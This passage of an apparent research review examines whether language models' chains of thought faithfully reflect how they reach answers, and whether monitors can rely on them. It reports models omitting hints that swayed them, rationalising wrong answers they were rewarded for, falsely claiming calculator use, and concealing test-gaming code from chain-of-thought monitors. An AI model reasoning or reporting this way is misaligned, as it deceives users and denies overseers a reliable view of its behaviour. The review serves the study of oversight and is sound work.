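This is a problem for Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, who conclude that answers are often independent of the chain. They replaced the vectors at all the chain's tokens with vectors from a run without a chain and measured how far the log-probability of the answer fell. They then did the same at an equal number of random positions outside the chain. Their score is

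(Δ_chain − Δ_control) / (Δ_chain + Δ_control)

where each Δ is a fall in log-probability and negative scores count as zero. A score of 1 means that only the chain mattered, and 0 means that patching the chain did no more damage than patching elsewhere.

The main results come from eight questions put to a model with half a billion parameters. Four questions, including both factual ones, had an average score of zero, and the highest average was 0.56. But the other four, two in arithmetic and two in logic, reached 1 at particular layers. The study therefore shows that this small model sometimes answered without relying on its chain, but not that it usually did.

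### Answers settled before the text ends

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked how early in a chain the final answer is settled. They studied two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, on general knowledge questions from MMLU and graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond.

Boppana and colleagues compared three ways of predicting the final answer from part of a chain. A probe read the model's internal vectors. Forced answering cut the chain short and prompted the model for its answer. A monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text and reported whether it had indicated an answer yet. If the probe could predict the answer long before the monitor, the text still read as undecided when the model's answer was largely settled. They call such text performative.

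On the general knowledge questions, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the beginning, while the monitor caught up only later. On the science questions, all three started near chance and mostly improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the probe's and the monitor's rates of improvement was 0.417 on general knowledge and only 0.012 on science. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so some of that model's text on the harder science questions was performative too.

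One question asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with more than 90% confidence from the first step, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

The model's answer can change even after a probe predicts it with high confidence. On a question about printing part of a Python list, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that would have been right for Python 2. At step 38, the chain of thought began to discuss how Python 3 differs, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another option. If the researchers had stopped the model as soon as the probe was confident, they would have missed this switch. Such reversals were rare enough that stopping at 95% confidence kept 97% of the accuracy on general knowledge questions and used 68% fewer tokens.

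Boppana and colleagues also used the probe to study phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider". In 215 of 522 general knowledge answers, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout. Backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations appeared less than half as often per step in these answers as in the rest, which suggests that the phrases tend to accompany real uncertainty. But the phrases did not consistently come before or after shifts in the probe's prediction. They tended to follow a shift in some settings and precede it in others, and the pattern changed with the settings of the analysis.

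### Steps that seem to do nothing

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, a study from Northeastern University and Berkeley, scored every step in a chain separately. They change the numbers in a step slightly, ask the model for its answer immediately after that step, and record how much the probability of the original final answer changes. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The score for step s is the average size of the two changes:

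score(s) = ½ · (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

The part with earlier steps intact measures whether the model needs this step when it has all the others. The part with earlier steps altered measures whether this step can lead the model to the answer when the earlier ones are unreliable.

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On competition-style mathematics, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, as were about 35% of those written by Kimi-K2.6, a model with around a trillion parameters. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on AIME problems, only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3.

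The score can miss important steps. Suppose a model has just written 6198 in the five-number sum. If it must answer immediately, with three numbers still to add, it will probably get the sum wrong whether the text contains 6198 or 6208. The probability of 21208 is close to zero in both cases, so the step scores close to zero, even though the model might use 6198 in its next addition. This may be why most low-scoring steps are intermediate calculations and why later steps tend to score higher. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not capture every way a step affects the answer.

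They also deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps from finished chains, and a large model given the shortened chains kept most of its accuracy. As in other deletion tests, the remaining steps may already contain the results of the deleted ones. A training experiment gives stronger evidence that some text is unnecessary. After training on 300 shortened chains, a 30-billion-parameter model wrote 488 tokens per problem instead of 732, and its accuracy stayed at 88%.

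Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked at how a step's influence depends on its position. They corrupt one step, delete everything after it and ask for the answer. They then measure the model's margin, which is the gap between its score for the correct answer and its score for the best wrong one, and calculate

100 × (margin with the full chain − margin with the corrupted chain) / |margin with the full chain|

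A result of 50 means half the margin is gone, and a negative result means the model has become more confident in the correct answer.

Ye and colleagues report that influence peaks 70% to 85% of the way through a chain, at a point they call the reasoning horizon, and then falls sharply. Their results only partly support this, since three of the nine peaks they list (for three models on three tasks) lie in that range and four lie in the last tenth of the chain. They also acknowledge that their method does not separate the effect of the error from the effect of cutting the chain.

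Gemma-2-9B got 99% of a set of logic puzzles right, but its score was −52.5, meaning that corrupting the chain made it more confident in the correct answer. Ye and colleagues infer that the model had worked out the answer without the chain and that the chain hindered it. The edits themselves may also have contributed, because the puzzles had true-or-false answers and at least some edits negated a statement like "every wumpus is a zumpus", which could have pushed the model towards "false".

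The measured effect of an error in the written steps depends heavily on the test, even for the same model. On school maths problems from GSM8K, corrupting a step reduced Gemma-2-9B's margin by 61.5% in Ye and colleagues' test, while only 3.9% of the errors carried through to its answer in Jia and Mu's test. Ye and colleagues made the model answer straight after the error, whereas Jia and Mu let it keep writing, which gave it a chance to recover.

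A step's position has opposite effects in the two kinds of test. When the model could continue, errors in the first quarter of the chain reached the answer 33.5% of the time, compared with 22.5% for errors three quarters of the way through, because more steps can build on an early error. When the model must answer at once, a late step matters more because it is closer to the answer.

Researchers also disagree about which kinds of sentence matter. *Thought Anchors* (2025) tests a sentence by having the model rewrite its reasoning from that sentence onward many times, rather than by inserting an error. It keeps the versions in which the replacement sentence says something different, and measures the original sentence's importance by how much the final answers in those versions differ from the answers when the original is left in place. By this measure, sentences that make a plan or express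 uncertainty matter more than sentences that calculate or recall a fact.

That seems to contradict Singh and Hakkani-Tür, who found that numbers and symbols are the tokens a model can least do without. But a model can often plan a solution in several ways, whereas if it needs 8 × 35, it will nearly always write 280 somewhere. Replacing the calculation therefore changes little, because the model soon does it again. The method finds the points where a solution could have gone differently, so it can miss an essential result.

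### Stronger models

Findings differ on whether stronger models depend less on their written steps. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models depended less on their chains, and Boppana and colleagues found that larger models' answers were settled earlier. But Zhao and colleagues found fewer low-scoring steps in larger models, and in Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's experiment the stronger model made more use of its written names.

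In that experiment, Qwen3-1.7B gave the predicted answer after 54.8% of patches, compared with 76.9% for Qwen3-4B. The smaller model's rate also fell as the number of facts grew, from 68.4% with two facts to 29.7% with six, while the larger model's stayed between 75% and 79%. This looks like the reverse of Jia and Mu's gradient, because the weaker model's steps seemed to matter less on harder questions. Some of the decline may come from the scoring. After a patch at the first of six steps, the model has to look up five more facts correctly to reach the predicted answer, and a weak model is more likely to get one wrong.

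The type of task probably explains much of the disagreement. Large models can often answer a school science question without writing any steps, so they need a chain less. No model could have learned made-up facts about invented names during training, and linking six of them in a single forward pass is hard even for the stronger model. When both models have to write out steps, the stronger one may be better at using them.

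Zhao and colleagues' result may have another cause. Their test makes the model answer immediately after each step. A stronger model can do more of the remaining work in one pass, so a change in the step is more likely to affect its answer.

The studies sometimes measure different things. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, also report that larger models are more faithful. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's vectors into features, only a few of which are active at a time. They identified the features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after a chain, removed them from the direct run, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. A large fall means that the direct answer depends on features that are also present after the chain. A model that did not need its chain could score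 very well on this test, but Lanham and colleagues would count it as ignoring its reasoning.

### Backup routes

Any test that edits the written steps can also miss a step the model used, because the edit may cause the model to get the answer another way. Suppose a model normally gets 17868 by reading 15250 from the text and adding 2618, but adds up the first four numbers in the question when the written figure doesn't fit the text around it. If a researcher changes 15250 to 15350, the model still writes 17868. The step then looks unnecessary, although the model used it in the original run.

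Jia and Mu's 94.5% for school maths is open to this objection. They argue that if the model recovers the correct answer, the written chain did not determine it, but a model that solves 86.5% of such problems can often recalculate the lost value from the question. The same possibility limited what could be concluded from the transplants between rows of dots.

Edits can also exaggerate a step's importance. Some of Jia and Mu's insertions confidently assert a wrong option, which a model would be very unlikely to do after reasoning correctly. If the model then chooses that option, this shows that a confident assertion at that point can influence its answer, but not that the model had relied on the sentence the assertion replaced.

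Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, found evidence of backup routes in an actual model. At Brown University, they had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B add pairs of three-digit numbers in a fixed format. For 111 + 435, the chain reads

111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546

Here 511 appears twice, first as a result and then as a number to add to. When the researchers changed both copies to 611, the model continued with 641 every time. It did so only 21.1% of the time when they changed just the second copy, and 9.4% of the time when they changed just the first. So the model used the written figure, but reliably only when the two copies agreed. The same was true at the end of the chain, which states the sum twice. Changing only the last copy never altered the model's answer, while changing both altered it 99.2% of the time. Editing one copy at a time would therefore have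 suggested that the model mostly ignored its chain.

When the copies of 511 differed, the model usually still wrote 541, which neither copy alone explains. Kang and colleagues think the model calculated the figure from the original two numbers, which is easy enough for a model of this size.

They then tested whether the edit itself caused the switch. They recorded the model's attention patterns in unedited runs on 20 other sums and imposed them on runs in which they had changed the second 511. The model then wrote the altered result 73.3% of the time, up from 21.1%. Imposing attention patterns from edited runs gave 14.7%, so the increase didn't come merely from fixing the attention. In unedited runs, then, the model probably does use the second 511, and the edit shifts its attention elsewhere.

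The effect also depended on which layers were changed. When the researchers changed the vectors in layers 5 to 19 instead of the token itself, the model's result usually changed to match. Changes in earlier layers mostly had no effect. Kang and colleagues suggest that the first few layers detect the inconsistency and redirect attention early enough to affect the output. By the later layers, the output is already determined.

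Zhao and colleagues' experiments also suggest that a model can switch between using a step and bypassing it. They computed the average difference between the model's vectors at high-scoring and low-scoring steps. When a 7-billion-parameter model had ignored an altered step and answered correctly, adding this difference at that step made the answer wrong in 55% of cases, compared with 4% for a random vector. Adding the difference also increased the model's attention to the step. Jia and Mu ran a similar experiment on Gemma-2-9B with a direction learned from their behavioural labels, but it had almost no effect. The switch may be harder to find in some models, or the noisy labels may have produced the wrong direction.

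Letting the model keep writing after an edit creates a different difficulty, because the model can recover from the error before it answers. Kang and colleagues read 60 such continuations. In 44, the model pointed out the error and corrected it, and in two it carried the error through to the answer. In eight, it continued with the error but then simply stated the correct sum. In the remaining six, it added a step that cancelled the error. After an edit to 252 + 175, for example, it wrote 252 + 500 − 325, which brings the total back to 427. Adding such a step looks like justifying an answer the model already had. An open correction is harder to interpret, but it at least shows that the model took the altered step into account. Under Lanham and colleagues' measure, all but the two wrong answers count as signs that the chain didn't matter, because they end in the original answer.

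These findings come from three-digit addition, which GPT-OSS-20B can do without a chain of thought. A backup route requires another way to get the value, so backup routes should be less common on problems the model cannot solve without writing out steps. Kang and colleagues expect some to remain even there, because each step of a hard problem may still be easy.

*Thought Anchors* replaces a step with something the model might have written itself, so the replacement contains no planted error for the model to react to. But the model can still bring the missing idea back later in the chain. *Thought Branches* (2025) calls this resilience and measures it by counting how many times a researcher has to remove an idea before it stops returning. It then compares the original answers only with those from chains in which the idea never appears. This comparison is fair if the idea is a plan the model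 could have done without, but if it is a calculation that every correct solution needs, almost all the chains without it will have gone wrong for some other reason.

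## Whether text that computes can also explain

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, can add 36 and 59 in a single forward pass. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the method it uses. When they asked the model how it had added the numbers, it described a different method.

To trace the calculation, the researchers built a substitute network that approximates the model but is made of features, units that often represent something a person can name. They then graphed which features influenced which. For 36 + 59, the graph showed two parallel routes that together give 95. One estimated the size of the answer, going from "a number near 36 plus a number near 60" to "a sum near 92". The other found the last digit, going from "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" to "a sum ending in 5".

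The last-digit feature also appeared in other contexts, such as a journal citation in which the model had to work out the year of volume 36. When the researchers swapped it for the feature that adds two numbers ending in 9, the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the model uses the feature to add.

When asked how it had got 95, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues think this explanation doesn't match the model's actual method because the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while training shaped the addition mechanism without any need for a description. Other models besides Haiku also use unfamiliar methods. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three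 of them represent numbers as points on a kind of helix, and propose that they add by manipulating it.

The model described carrying after it had answered, so the description can't have helped produce the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, and if the model had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1" there, later passes could have used the 5 and the 1. The Haiku example is therefore evidence that models can misreport their methods, but it doesn't show that the steps in a chain of thought contribute nothing to the answer.

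Lindsey and colleagues also traced three chains written before the answer. In one, the model had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed it working out the square root of 64, as the text implied. In another, it had to find the cosine of 23,423. It wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation.

In the third, the model had to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the user claimed to have got 4 by hand. The model wrote 0.8 for the cosine. In the graph, this figure depended on the user's 4 and the coming multiplication by 5, so the model had worked backwards from the suggested answer. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the chain ended at that answer instead. In the square-root problem, a suggestion did not change the final answer.

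Like a partial sum copied from the prompt, the 0.8 could be load-bearing and still mislead a reader about where it came from.

These cases don't show how common such chains are. The tracing method gave satisfying results on only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and they chose these examples with a clear guess about what they would find.

### Causes that chains leave out

Researchers usually measure how often a chain omits a cause by planting a cause in the prompt. Miles Turpin and others did this in 2023 by adding misleading cues to prompts, such as a pattern in the positions of the correct answers or a suggestion from a supposed expert. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that the cues influenced the models' answers, but the chains did not mention them.

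Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic (2025) ran a similar test on two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Some hints were fairly innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A, while others were more troubling, such as a message giving the answer and telling the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system. When a hint influenced the answer, it appeared in Claude's chain of thought 25% of the time on average, and in R1's 39% of the time. Chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that included it, so a preference for brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

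The researchers then rewarded Claude for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. It learned to choose them on more than 99% of prompts, but in more than half of the test settings its chains mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. The chains often contained arguments that the wrong answer was right.

Newer models seem to do better, though the rates depend heavily on how one counts. Young gave 12 open reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, with hints pointing to a wrong option. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to that option after a written hint. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little relation to model size.

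DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost double the figure from Anthropic. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed in the meantime, and the judges probably used different standards. Young also scored every chain by a second method, with rather different results:

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this option before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
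| A professor favours this option | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question contain the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The second method began with a search for key phrases and counted any mention of the professor as an acknowledgement. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain relied on the hint. Apparently nearly all the chains mentioned the professor, but only about half gave the professor's opinion as a basis for the answer. A reader of the other half would learn that the hint was present, but not that it affected the answer.

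A simple keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the final responses. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

Planted hints are rare in ordinary use. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) instead asked plain factual questions in both directions. For example, they asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro, and whether the Salar is south of the river. One answer must be yes, but the model answered no in 198 of 200 attempts at the first question and 126 of 200 at the second. For the first, it correctly reasoned that the river is in India, in the Northern Hemisphere, and that the Salar is a salt flat in Argentina, in the Southern. For the second, it argued that "south of" has no practical meaning for places so far apart.

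Arcuschin and colleagues infer that the model was inclined to answer no to questions of this form and wrote reasons to fit that answer. In support, they found that a probe could partly predict such inclinations from the network before the chain began. They acknowledge that the wording of the question may instead affect which facts the model recalls.

One study tested 4,834 pairs of questions and counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the difference matched its general bias towards yes or no on similar questions. The rate was 13.49% for GPT-4o mini, 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it was 0.04%, or two pairs, with up to 1,024 tokens of thinking. With up to 64,000 tokens, it rose to 0.25%, mostly on questions that the model had sometimes declined to answer under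 the lower limit but now answered with made-up reasons.

These rates can't be compared directly with the much higher ones from the hint experiments, because they have different denominators. Anthropic's figures cover only cases in which a hint had influenced the answer, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues' figures cover all the pairs, and in most of them the model probably had no hidden inclination to report.

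A chain of thought can also present a guess as a proof. One problem from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for university students, asked for every whole number n for which an equation had a solution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a solution for n = 1, tried one example for n = 2, which failed, and wrote that a "careful examination" had ruled out all larger values. Its answer was correct. Arcuschin and colleagues found unacknowledged leaps of this kind in 13 of the model's 69 correct solutions, and in 5 of 114 when it used extended thinking.

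### One text for two purposes

Levy and colleagues, who describe reasoning tokens as stored state, suggest a reason to expect such failures. Combined with a point about training, their argument runs as follows:

1. A model has only one sequence of tokens in which to store what later passes need and to describe what it is doing.
2. The text that best serves later passes may differ from the text that best describes the process.
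3. Training that rewards only the final answer favours text that serves later passes, whether or not it describes anything.
4. So this training gives us no reason to expect a faithful explanation.

Levy and colleagues pose the conflict between computation and explanation as an open question. The state most useful for computation might be repetitive, out of order or unintelligible to people, and forcing it into a clear English narrative might remove something the computation depends on.

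A single sequence has room for both computation and explanation because it can get longer. A model can write 15250 for its own use and add a remark about where the figure came from. The remark uses extra tokens but doesn't displace the number. A greater difficulty, which Levy and colleagues also raise, is that the model would have to represent its own computation to describe it. Haiku's account of carrying suggests that it can't do this even for a two-digit sum.

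That difficulty matters most if an explanation has to cover what happens inside each forward pass, which Barez and colleagues don't require. By their standard, the same text can both compute and explain. In the five-number sum, the model needs the figure 15250 to continue in the next pass, and a reader needs the same figure to follow the calculation.

A chain of thought can support the computation without explaining the answer when a cause of the answer doesn't need to be written down. A hint stays in the prompt, where every later pass can attend to it, and an inclination to answer no is presumably in the weights, available without any text. Stating either one would help the reader but do almost nothing for the computation. This may be why the best-documented omissions are of hints and inclinations rather than intermediate results.

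One claim is that the best text for computing may be a poor description of the computation. The main reply is that training on human writing discourages private codes. But such training does little to rule out omissions, since chains that leave out a hint are already in ordinary English. Human writing may even encourage omissions, since published solutions seldom record the guess that came before the proof, and people don't always mention whose opinion swayed them.

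The claim about rewards is correct but incomplete, because leaving the text ungraded can also protect its value as an explanation. According to OpenAI, a reasoning model learns through reinforcement learning that its chain is private and that nothing it writes there will be punished. It therefore has no incentive to make its reasoning look respectable, whereas a model that reasons in its visible reply has to follow all the rules for replies.

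*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that rewarding only a model's answers sometimes unintentionally makes its chains of thought more revealing, and links the improvement to the model settling into a narrower range of reasoning patterns. But when the chains were more revealing, the model often attended less to them while answering, so the improvement didn't necessarily come from its answers depending more on the written steps.

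Anthropic researchers trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard mathematics and programming problems, rewarding only the outcome. At first, its chains of thought mentioned hints more often, with relative increases of 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another. The rates then levelled off at 28% and 20%, despite much more training.

### When the model needs the steps

Scott Emmons and others made a distinction in 2025 that explains some of this variation. A chain serves as computation when the model needs the written steps to reach its answer, and as rationalisation when the model could have reached the answer without them and the text only justifies it. The title of their paper, *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, states the main finding. The hint experiments mostly test rationalisation, because a model can copy an option given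 in the prompt without any reasoning. The Anthropic researchers note that their questions were not hard enough to require a chain.

Anthropic found that chains were less faithful on harder questions, and *Monitorability as a Free Gift* also reports lower scores on harder tasks. A question can be hard because it takes many steps or because the model lacks the knowledge to answer it. If a model can't answer a graduate-level science question, it may have only the hint to rely on, and a long chain can still be a rationalisation. By contrast, a model that has to add five numbers in steps needs the partial sums to reach the total. Harder questions should produce more faithful chains only when the model needs the written steps to answer them.

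The length of a chain is also ambiguous, because a long chain may contain more of the computation or more justification of a hinted answer. *Monitoring Monitorability*, which tests how well a reader can predict a model's behaviour from its chain, finds that longer chains are typically more revealing and that the behaviour of leading models is mostly but not perfectly predictable this way. In Anthropic's tests, however, the unfaithful chains were longer than the faithful ones.

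In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) examine what necessity guarantees. They use the conditional mutual information

I(O; Z | X)

where X is the prompt, Z the chain and O the output. It measures how much the chain reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already has the prompt. If a model can't do a task without its chain, they argue, this quantity must be greater than zero. They also prove that a chain can help a reader predict some property of the output only if it is greater than zero.

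The argument from necessity has an exception. Suppose a model always answers the five-number sum with 21208. The output is then certain before anyone reads the chain, so the mutual information between the chain and the output is zero, even if the model couldn't have found the answer without its partial sums. Mutual information measures how closely the output varies with the chain, which is not quite the same as how much the model needs the chain.

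A positive value also doesn't guarantee that the chain will be useful to a reader. For a programming problem, a chain that mentioned only the variable names would carry information about the program but wouldn't help anyone judge whether it worked. Anwar and colleagues add that a chain can give a positive value when it merely quotes the answer or justifies one that was already settled.

If a model can't reach its answer without its chain of thought, this shows only that the answer depends on something in those tokens. Models probably use most words in their ordinary sense, so it is reasonable to read the necessary steps at face value. But the chain may still omit other causes. For example, a model could need every step of a long calculation but have chosen the method because of a remark in the prompt that doesn't appear in the chain.

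Even this limited claim interests AI developers, because it means that some reasoning has to appear where people can read it. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, Meek, Sprejer and colleagues assume that any long serial reasoning has to pass through the text. A 2025 paper by Tomek Korbak and others calls the resulting chance to inspect models "a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety". It is fragile because training that optimizes the chain itself can make it less revealing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cites the paper in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) and recommends that companies consider monitorability when they develop and release models.

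### What a partial explanation is worth

An incomplete chain can still be informative, but what it includes is stronger evidence than what it omits. Suppose a hint influences a model's answer half the time, and the chain mentions the hint in 25% of those cases and never in the others. If the chain mentions the hint, we know the hint influenced the answer. If it doesn't, the probability of influence falls only from 50% to about 43%. With a mention rate of 89.9%, the best in Young's study, it would fall to about 9%.

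Barez and colleagues' warning is therefore justified when someone treats a clean chain as proof that nothing improper influenced the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues similarly conclude that chains are more useful for finding flawed reasoning than for certifying that an answer is correct. They also cite the blogger nostalgebraist, who argues that other ways of explaining models have similar problems with faithfulness and convey less than a chain does.

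How strongly a model's silence about a hint suggests unfaithfulness also depends on the kind of hint. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints in logic puzzles 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Some of that gap may not reflect unfaithfulness, because a helpful hint may have had no influence to report if it agreed with the answer the model would have reached anyway.

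### Training chains to be informative

If training on answers alone leaves gaps in the chain, developers could reward the chain for filling them. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) try this in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, published in October. They have the model write several chains and outputs for the same prompt. The reward for a chain z with output o is

(1/|o|) · [log π(o | x, z) − log(average of π(o | x, zₖ) over all the chains)]

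where π(o | x, z) is the probability the model gives the output after prompt x and chain z, and |o| is the length of the output in tokens. The reward is high when the output is much likelier after its own chain than after the others. Suppose there are four chains, and a one-token output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after the other three. The average is 0.3, and the reward is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the output were equally likely after all four chains, the reward would be zero.

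A model could earn this reward by developing a private code that linked each chain to its output. To discourage this, a second term penalises changes in how likely an output is after a given chain, so that a chain that used to lead to one answer still leads to it. The method also focuses on the less informative chains, because otherwise the average could rise through improvements to chains that were already clear.

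The first experiment started with a GPT-OSS-120B model trained to write shorter chains. A language model graded the chains from 0 to 4 on whether they contained all the reasoning needed for the answer and whether a person could follow them. On graduate-level science questions, the combined score had fallen from 3.794 to 3.480 as the chains got shorter. The new training recovered 56.3% of that loss while keeping 80.2% of the reduction in tokens. On AIME problems, which the model had not been trained on, it recovered 23.6% of the loss and kept 72.5% of the reduction.

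This is some of the most direct evidence on whether computation and explanation compete for space. When training penalizes the use of tokens, it removes some of what a reader would want. But the loss was small, and on the science questions the model could restore more than half of it with about a fifth of the tokens it had saved.

The grades don't show that the chains became more faithful. The grader saw only the text, and a good rationalisation can also be complete and easy to follow. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human approval as a test of faithfulness applies equally to a language model's approval. The reward has the same weakness, because it concerns the link between the chain and the output. A chain could score well if it gave strong support for a hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

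In another experiment, the starting model usually wrote programs that passed the tests it could see but failed a hidden one, and its chains concealed this. A monitor reading the chains caught only 1.4% of these programs. After the new training, the monitor caught 37.4%, and the share of such programs fell from 86.3% to 26.6%. Anwar and colleagues distinguish revelation, in which the chain exposes what the model was already doing, from replacement, in which the model changes both its reasoning and its behaviour. The fall in such programs suggests that much of the improvement was replacement.

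When Anwar and colleagues also applied the method to models whose chains nobody had deliberately degraded, reasoning that affected the final answer became more common. The method can therefore make chains contribute more to the computation as well as make them more readable. However, a step that affects the answer can still misrepresent how the model produced that step, as the 0.8 for the cosine may have done.
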